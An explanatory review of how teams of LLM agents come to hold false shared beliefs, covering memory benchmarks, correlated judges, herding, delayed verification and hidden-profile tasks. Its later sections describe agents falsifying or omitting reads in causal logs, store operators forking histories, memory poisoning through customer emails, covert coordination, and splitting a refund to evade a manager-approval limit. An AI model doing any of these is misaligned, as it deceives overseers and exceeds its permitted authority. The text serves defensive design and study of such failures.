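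When the store held one false belief and no true one, the consumer asserted the false value in 97% to 99% of cases. When the store also held a true belief, the consumer gave only the false value in 15% of 160 cases and both values in another 29%. The share of cases in which it gave only a false value rose to 42% when the store held three or more false beliefs and one true one.

The content was fictional and the consumer had no other source to check it against. An agent that can open the original policy might check it there. The result still shows that models don't treat a record as doubtful merely because nothing else supports it.

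Repetition mattered less than the refund story suggests. When the researchers stopped the Claude agents from reading the store, the agents proposed 2.2 claims per set-up instead of 8.3, so most of their earlier claims followed from reading each other's records. But the number of false records barely changed, from 28 to 27 across 60 set-ups. The falsehoods came from the agents' original sources, and repetition only made them look better supported. The store accepted every claim in this test, and Li and colleagues did not test whether repetition lets more falsehoods through when the store counts supporting records.

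### Counting sources instead of records

Provenance can expose the false support. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, trace each record back to its roots, the original sources that depend on nothing else in the store. If *R*(*u*) is the set of accepted roots of record *u*, two records *u* and *v* count as independent only if

*R*(*u*) ≠ ∅, *R*(*v*) ≠ ∅ and *R*(*u*) ∩ *R*(*v*) = ∅.

The summary, the template and the help page all have the customer's message as their only root, so the three confirmations count as one. Two sources that share any root do not count as independent. If the help page also drew on an email from management, it would still not be independent of the summary, even though the email is new evidence.

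The rule also depends on accurate links, and the benchmark includes cases where software has to infer them. In one set of tests, an agent received a false claim and a copy of it from a second source. The table gives the share of set-ups in which the agent then asserted the claim.

| Rule for accepting a claim | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
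| Require two sources whose wording differs | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Require an authoritative source | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Require two sources, with the true copying history known | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last rule can't be used in practice, because the researchers gave it the answer key. Even with the key, it could not tell true claims from false ones. When two sources were independent, it accepted 95% of the false claims and 90% of the true ones. Rules against copies also reject many true claims. Across the four models, the rules that required differently worded sources accepted 12% to 31% of false claims but only 5% to 13% of true ones.

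### Three checkers with the same blind spot

Suppose three agents check each new rule, and each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), and a majority is wrong in 2.8%. If their errors always coincide, both figures are 10%, and the second and third checkers add nothing.

Real models fall between these extremes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

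*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. With the same correlation, the shop's three checkers would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent checkers.

Agents can agree on something false even when they read separate sources. Suppose one agent reads management's email and another reads the printed policy, and both texts set a limit of "50 per purchase". If both agents use the same model, both may take "purchase" to mean a single item when management meant the whole order. Their records would then agree but be wrong. Provenance shows that the records came from separate texts, but not that both agents are prone to the same misreading.

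Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The vote scored lower even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

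A second check is therefore useful only if it fails in different ways from the agents. For example, ordinary code can compare an amount with a limit, and a manager knows what "purchase" was supposed to mean.

### Agents that follow the count

Agents also copy each other's choices. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this conformity and a shared base model as separate causes of false consensus.

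*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 168,480 agents, based on 13 models, recommended unfamiliar songs from their titles and lyrics. Some agents could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. Seeing these counts shifted their choices away from those of agents that chose alone, on average about nine times as much as in a similar experiment with people. For all 13 models, when the songs were also listed in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did.

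More capable models conformed less, and song preferences have no right answer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to factual questions. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) tested verifiable facts and found nearly all the agents highly vulnerable to collective false memories. A simple precaution is to have each checker record its answer before it can see the others'.

### Corrections that arrive late

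A verifier needs time to read a claim and find evidence, and the other agents keep working in the meantime. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studies what happens when the correction is based on an old error. In the simplest version, with *e*(*t*) as the error in round *t*, α as the strength of the correction and ℓ as the delay in rounds,

*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − α*e*(*t* − ℓ).

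Suppose the agents' estimate of today's refunds is 100 too high and α is 0.5. Without a delay, the error falls to 50, then 25, then 12.5. With a delay of five rounds, the verifier subtracts 50 each round because it is still responding to the original error, and after six rounds the estimate is 200 too low. The error shrinks toward zero for any α between 0 and 2 when there is no delay, but a five-round delay lowers the upper limit to about 0.28.

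The first version of the paper, *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), reported the predicted oscillations in five open models and stated that factual answering eliminated them. The September revision is more cautious about both claims.

On the oscillations, Itkin now reports that estimates varied more with the longer delay in five of six models. With Qwen3.6-35B, the variation was almost five times as large. But the test had only eight numeric questions, a separate program calculated each correction, and the prompt told the agents to apply that correction and use no outside knowledge. The agents were therefore passing on a delayed signal, so the test doesn't show that ordinary fact-checking behaves this way.

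In a new test with 400 factual questions, three agents revised their answers while reading four fixed wrong answers. They received a verifier's notes either immediately or five rounds late. The delay made little difference to how often the agents gave wrong answers. On one set of questions, they did so 11.8% of the time without the delay and 11.1% with it, and on the other, 7.8% in both cases. Whether the delay made the answers less stable is unknown, largely because the agents often declined to answer. The original explanation was that a factual error can't overshoot the truth, but Itkin now shows that such errors can still rise and fall if something keeps introducing new ones.

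In the refund example, the overshoot comes from repeating an adjustment. A verifier that has the right total can avoid it by sending "the total is 300" instead of "lower your estimate by 50".

### Separate estimates that cannot all be true

Agents can also produce a false overall picture without contradicting each other on any single question. Suppose a parcel arrives broken, and the damage happened either in the warehouse or in transit. One agent looks only at the warehouse and estimates a 60% chance that the damage happened there. Another looks only at the courier and estimates a 60% chance that it happened in transit. Each estimate is reasonable by itself, but they add up to 120%.

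*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026; preliminary versions at ICML 2026 workshops) measures the problem as the distance from the agents' estimates to the nearest set of probabilities that could all hold at once. For the parcel, that set is 50% and 50%, so the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. In one test, four specialist agents each estimated the chance that the year's largest stock-market launch by a US AI startup would come from a particular sector. The sectors covered every possibility, but none of the agents knew this, and their estimates added up to 250%.

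Across 1,876 groups of related questions, the combined estimates were inconsistent in 33% to 94% of cases, depending on how the questions were related. According to the conference abstract of *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, telling the specialists about the constraint reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it, and asking another model to reconcile the estimates sometimes made things worse.

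Ordinary code can repair the estimates by moving them to the nearest consistent set. For the four sectors, this means subtracting 37.5 percentage points from each estimate, unless that would make one negative. Someone must first declare that the sectors exclude each other and cover all possibilities. If that is false, the repair can make the estimates less accurate. The benefit also depends on how people use the estimates. On 1,770 bets with known outcomes, the repair gained 0.115 nats (a logarithmic measure of return) per bet under a simple betting rule, but only 0.006 when the bettor already made the probabilities consistent.

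### Agreement before the decisive fact comes out

A team may also hold all the facts it needs and agree too early to use them. Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study this in people. In these tasks, the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the facts that only one person knows point to the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents *HiddenBench*, a set of 65 such tasks for agents.

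In one scenario, four agents choose where to send people in an evacuation. They all know that West City has hotels ready, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is almost level with the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a fire has blocked that truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

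Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The researchers then tried two remedies on 18 of the tasks. In one, every agent disclosed everything it knew in its first message. In the other, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, did the same in a second round, and summarised the evidence before voting.

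| Model | Ordinary discussion | Share facts and doubts, then vote | Disclose everything first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% | 98.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% | Not tested |

The agents could clearly reason with the facts once they had them, but they failed to bring them up. Larger teams did worse, although the tasks also differed between team sizes. The researchers kept only tasks that agents almost always got wrong before talking, so the 30.1% figure is a poor guide to ordinary work. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. People have the same difficulty. A review of human studies that *Consilience* (2026) cites found that groups spend much more time discussing facts members have in common than facts only one member has.

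In the shop, each agent could write what it knows about a case into shared memory before anyone proposes a decision. This uses more context, but it prevents an early "approve" from ending the discussion.

### Keeping contested claims

These results support keeping some disagreement in the store. A true record that contradicts a false one gives later readers a chance to notice the error, as the consumer in the shared-memory benchmark often did. The disagreement has to be written down, because nobody can check what agents keep private.

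Telling agents to disagree is less reliable. On three of the hidden-profile tasks, making one of four GPT-4.1 agents argue against the others raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%. The same change lowered accuracy for Gemini-2.5-Flash agents from 88.9% to 30.6%, apparently because they already shared their facts well. A dissenting agent can also do harm when the matter is settled, for example by disputing a limit that the shop's management has just confirmed.

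*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps disagreements in memory without requiring agents to argue. It marks each record as proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. In the paper's example, one agent reads the official approval policy, while another reports the previous procedure from an old note. A majority vote or a summary would leave only one answer. LatticeMind confirms the official version and keeps the other as contested, with its source, so the next agent can see that another agent disagreed and why its claim was not confirmed.

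When the system tracks the state of a software project, it handles a new claim about an existing entry as follows:

1. If the value is the same, it adds the new source to the existing entry and does not create another record.
2. If the value differs, the claim with stronger evidence becomes current. Code changes count for more than notes written by people.
3. If the evidence is equally strong, the newer claim wins.
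4. If that doesn't settle it, a language model decides.

The first rule would merge the shop's three records about regular customers into one entry with three sources. That entry could still look well supported unless the software also traced the sources to the same origin.

On 75 questions with conflicting evidence, LatticeMind answered 97% correctly, compared with 61% for a majority vote and 63% for a single agent that read everything. The researchers removed labels such as "authoritative source" so the system could not rely on them. All methods used the same model, Qwen3-Max. In a test of 50 questions, removing either the conflict check or the model that resolves conflicts lowered accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points. On four planning tests with few contradictions, the system did better than plain merging on three and worse on one. On records from real software projects, it scored 51%,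 compared with 61% for an ordinary summary, and its fixed fields sometimes missed relevant details.

The winning claim can still be false. If the official policy contains a typing error, LatticeMind will probably confirm the error and mark the correct note as contested. A later reader can find that note and question the decision, but if every agent has made the same mistake, the store contains no competing claim to keep.

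## False records, hostile content and conflicting aims

Vector clocks, read logs and derivation links are reliable only if whoever reports an event reports it truthfully. The guarantees for Bollig's merge guards and PlanFence depend on this assumption, which an agent, the software around it or the operator of the store can violate. In most systems the software writes the clocks and logs, so a model can't falsify them just by generating a false sentence. It may be able to falsify them by running commands that bypass or alter that software, if it has the access to do so.

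### A read left out of the clock

Suppose a team has only a policy agent and an approving agent, with clock entries in the order [policy, approver]. The policy agent writes "refund limit 50", stamped [1,0]. The approving agent reads this, then approves a refund of 80.

| What the approving agent reports | Clock of the approval | Relation to the new limit |
|---|---|---|
| The read, then the approval | [1,2] | After it |
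| Only the approval | [0,1] | Concurrent |
| The approval, then the read | [0,1] | Concurrent |

Only the first report is true. Either of the other two makes the approval look like an honest mistake by an agent that had not yet seen the limit.

An agent can also falsely report that one event led to another. For example, if it makes a payment before reading the manager's permission, it can report the two events in the opposite order, making the payment look authorised.

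### What one dishonest process can hide

A process is Byzantine if it may depart from its instructions in any way. Misra and Kshemkalyani (2025), in *Byzantine-tolerant detection of causality*, proved that a single Byzantine process makes it impossible to determine happens-before reliably in an asynchronous system, where there is no upper limit on how long a message takes or on how much faster one process runs than another. Their model also assumes that every process can message every other, that messages on each channel arrive in order, and that a Byzantine process can't impersonate other processes or create new ones. An agent that can launch sub-agents freely would violate the assumption about creating processes.

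Links can go missing because only the approving agent knows whether it received the limit before or after sending its approval. It can therefore hide the receipt or swap the two events. Cryptography doesn't prevent this, because the agent can sign a false order of events. Even if the other agents knew it was dishonest, they couldn't tell which reads it had hidden. However, if processes can crash but never report false information, causality remains detectable.

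Invented links are easier to rule out. Suppose every message goes to everyone through a reliable broadcast protocol and must list what its sender has received since its last broadcast. An honest process can then check that the listed messages exist, and the sender can't add to the list after sending it.

The results depend on the exact assumptions:

| System | Missing links | Invented links |
|---|---|---|
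| Asynchronous, direct messages, no cryptography, at least one Byzantine process | Possible | Possible |
| Asynchronous, reliable broadcast, fewer than a third Byzantine | Possible | Ruled out |
| Asynchronous, direct messages with cryptography, fewer than a third Byzantine | Possible | Ruled out, unless the link depends on a message's content being meaningful |
| Synchronous, 3*t* + 1 copies of each process, at most *t* of them Byzantine | Ruled out | Ruled out |
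| Synchronous, *f* Byzantine processes out of *n*, with *n* > *f* + 1 and no outside communication | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The negative results for asynchronous systems have one exception. If a chain of events runs only through honest processes, the others can detect it, although this may require cryptography when messages go to chosen groups. But nobody can tell whether such a chain exists without knowing who is honest, and Misra and Kshemkalyani describe their result as "of questionable practical use".

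The last two rows come from *Detecting causality in the presence of Byzantine processes* (Misra and Kshemkalyani, 2024), which covers synchronous systems, where the limits on delay and speed are known. The first method runs several copies of each process and accepts an event only if at least *t* + 1 copies report it. To tolerate one dishonest copy, each agent needs four copies, so one message between two agents becomes 16. This method also works in systems that are synchronous only some of the time.

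This method suits language models badly because it requires honest copies to produce the same output from the same input, which models don't guarantee. With four copies, it also fails if more than one is faulty, and copies of the same model may all be misled by the same hostile email.

The second method needs no copies. Each message goes to everyone encrypted, and its recipients can open it only at the end of a fixed cycle, with pieces of the key from the other processes. Everyone therefore knows the earliest time an agent could have read the message, so an agent can't reply to it and later claim that the reply came first. In a team of five with one dishonest member, a cycle has three rounds, and each message takes about 30 transmissions. The method covers only sending and receiving, because no other process can confirm what happens inside an agent. Two dishonest agents with a private channel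 can still hide a link, though they can't invent one.

A developer could make a team of agents synchronous by setting a deadline for every step. An honest agent that generates for too long would then count as faulty.

These results all concern processes that send messages. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (2026) leaves open whether a similar impossibility holds for the shared-memory version of the problem it studies. In practice, much of the difficulty goes away if the team can trust its shared store. When agents can get records only through a server that logs every read itself, as S-Bus does, the approving agent can't leave out its read of the limit. Misra and Kshemkalyani mention trusted components as a solution but point out that this assumes away the dishonesty.

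### Signatures and linked logs

A digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key signed a particular text. If the policy agent signs each limit, another agent can't forge one in its name without that key. But signatures don't stop anyone from deleting a record or presenting an old one as new.

A hash-linked log makes such changes detectable. A hash function *H* computes a short fingerprint of its input, and finding a second input with the same fingerprint is impractical. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

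*h*ₖ = *H*(*h*ₖ₋₁, entry *k*).

The latest fingerprint is the head of the log. Changing or removing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it, so an agent that saved an earlier head can detect the alteration.

The log protects only what someone has entered. If an approving agent never enters its read of the limit, the chain is still valid. Misra and Kshemkalyani explain that the fingerprints then confirm the false history.

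### A store that keeps two histories

The operator of a store can also show different agents different logs. Suppose the policy agent and the approving agent have both seen the limit of 100. The policy agent then lowers the limit, and the operator withholds this entry from the approving agent.

| Entry | History shown to the policy agent | History shown to the approving agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Refund limit 100" | "Refund limit 100" |
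| 2 | "Refund limit 50" | "Refund of 80 approved" |

Every signature is genuine and both chains are intact, so neither agent can detect the problem from its own history.

*Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage* (Mazières and Shasha, 2002) proves that the network file system SUNDR provides fork consistency even if the server doesn't follow the protocol. Under fork consistency, once two users' histories differ in a single operation, neither can see the other's later updates without exposing the server's misbehavior. *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) describes an implementation comparable in speed to NFS, a common network file system. However, fork consistency requires a reader to wait for anyone who is writing at the same time.

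In a signed, hash-linked log, a later entry can expose the fork. Suppose the policy agent next writes the shop's opening hours and signs the entry together with the head of its own history. If the store passes this entry to the approving agent, that agent's software detects that the entry doesn't continue its copy of the history. To avoid discovery, the operator must keep each agent from seeing the other's new entries from then on. If the agents have no contact outside the store, the fork can last indefinitely, and the shop keeps paying refunds under the old limit.

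The agents can tell a lagging view from a forked store by comparing heads directly. If the approving agent's head appears earlier in the policy agent's history, the approving agent is just behind. If neither head appears in the other's history, the store has forked. The agents have to compare heads over a channel that the store's operator doesn't control. A fork that begins just after one comparison lasts at least until the next, so a shop that compares heads once a day could pay a day's refunds under the wrong limit.

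### Proving who wrote a record

Knowing who wrote a record doesn't establish that it is true. The policy agent's signature on "refund limit 500" is valid even if a manager mistyped 50 or lied about the limit.

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested writer attribution on MemClaw, their own commercial memory service. They wrote 50 chains of four records each, such as an observation about a system failure followed by a hypothesis, a fix and a check. Every record after the first named its parent. They then followed the links back from the last record of each chain. The median fetch took 0.29 seconds. All 50 chains were complete and all 200 records had the right writer, so the true success rate per chain is probably above 93%.

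The test shows that MemClaw preserves identities and links in storage, but it didn't include any attempts to forge them. When a credential belongs to a single agent, the service takes the writer's identity from it and discards any name the agent supplies, which should make impersonation harder. But the parent links came from the writer, so a dishonest agent could name a false parent or none.

Identifying an agent correctly also doesn't protect records if the software fails to check that agent's permissions. In another of their tests, MemClaw correctly identified an agent that lacked permission to read another group's records, but returned one anyway because it didn't check permissions for that type of request. After the operator fixed this, all 36 such attempts failed.

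Sometimes only the text survives, for instance after someone pastes it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for such cases in which each agent's software slightly shifts the model's word choices according to a secret key. An auditor who holds all the keys can then estimate which agent wrote each passage. The method relies on agents honestly applying their own keys and on a trusted auditor, so it helps more with lost records than with deception.

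### Hostile content from a correctly identified source

An attacker may not need to falsify any records to mislead an agent. For example, a customer can write "company policy allows refunds up to 100" in an email, and the shared memory can accurately label it as a customer's email. The attack succeeds if an agent treats the sentence as policy. This is called memory poisoning, and Ding and colleagues point out that it can cause harm long after the attacker's session has ended.

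Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, proposes a defence that caps how much a source can influence a belief. The system, Nous, stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates these with Bayes' rule whenever a new report arrives. Each report has a reliability

*r* = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording).

Confident wording therefore can't raise a report above its source's cap. Without the cap, an attacker can use confident wording to get false reports rated as reliable. Singh's software gave confidently worded false reports an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones.

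In the main simulation, four trusted reports established a true value, then an attacker added false values through a source with a trust of 0.2. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Method | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Take the majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust confident wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
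| Cap by source | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The defence held for trust of up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. With two possible values, each report multiplies the odds in favour of its value by *r*/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the trust placed in the report. At 0.5 this factor is 1, so repetition has no effect. At 0.55 it is 1.22, and 50 reports multiply the odds by about 23,000. Four trusted reports with *r* = 0.9 multiply the odds by only 6,561 in the other direction.

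The limit of 0.5 applies only when there are two possible values. Nous spreads the remaining probability over all the other values, so the break-even point is one divided by the number of values. With ten possible refund limits, it would be 0.1, and a flood of reports from a source with a trust of 0.2 could succeed.

The same arithmetic causes the defence's main drawback. A report from a source below the break-even point makes the system less confident in the reported value, even if the report is true. When Singh sent genuine corrections through a source with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the noisiest scenarios. If the shop gave customer emails a trust of 0.3, a customer who correctly reported an error on the help page would make the system more confident in the error.

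An attacker can also get false content into the store through a trusted agent. If the summarising agent turns the customer's email into a policy note, and the note inherits that agent's trust level, the cap no longer applies. In Singh's tests, such attacks always succeeded unless the content kept the low trust level of its original source. Preserving that level requires tracking content through every tool and summary, which Singh describes but does not implement. The derivation links discussed earlier could show where content came from, if they were complete and accurate.

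Singh also assigned the trust levels by hand and used synthetic tests, so the zeros show that the rule works as designed when someone has rated every source correctly. The rule applies to false facts, but a hostile text may instead contain an instruction, such as "send the customer list to this address". Margalit and colleagues mention two systems, CaMeL and Fides, that label data by origin or sensitivity and enforce rules on what agents may do with it.

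### Agents that agree on the facts but want different things

Two agents can hold the same true beliefs and still make opposite decisions. Suppose both estimate a 20% chance that a claim for 40 is fraudulent, so paying it has an expected loss of 8. One agent is instructed to count losing an honest customer as a loss of 30. Its expected loss from refusing is 0.8 × 30 = 24, so it pays. The other is instructed to count it as a loss of 5. Its expected loss from refusing is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so it refuses. Sharing more records would not resolve the disagreement, because the agents already agree on the facts.

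Such differences can do damage. Suppose two agents that approve claims share one daily budget, and the shop rates each by how satisfied its own customers are. Both know exactly how much is left. Each has a reason to pay doubtful claims early, before the other spends the money, and customers with valid claims in the afternoon get nothing. Agents may also coordinate covertly, and their decisions can then look independent when they are not.

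Accurate information can help an agent do harm. Suppose refunds above 50 per order need a manager's approval. An agent that wants to refund 80 without asking can split it into two payments of 40, but it needs to know the true limit to be sure each payment falls below it. An honest agent that thinks the limit applies to each item might make the same two payments. The payments alone don't show whether the agent evaded the limit or misread it, since an agent's actions depend on its aims as well as its beliefs. Changing the record to "refund limit 50 per order" should correct the misreading but wouldn't change the aim. Payment software that applies the limit to the total refunded on an order would stop the split in either case.
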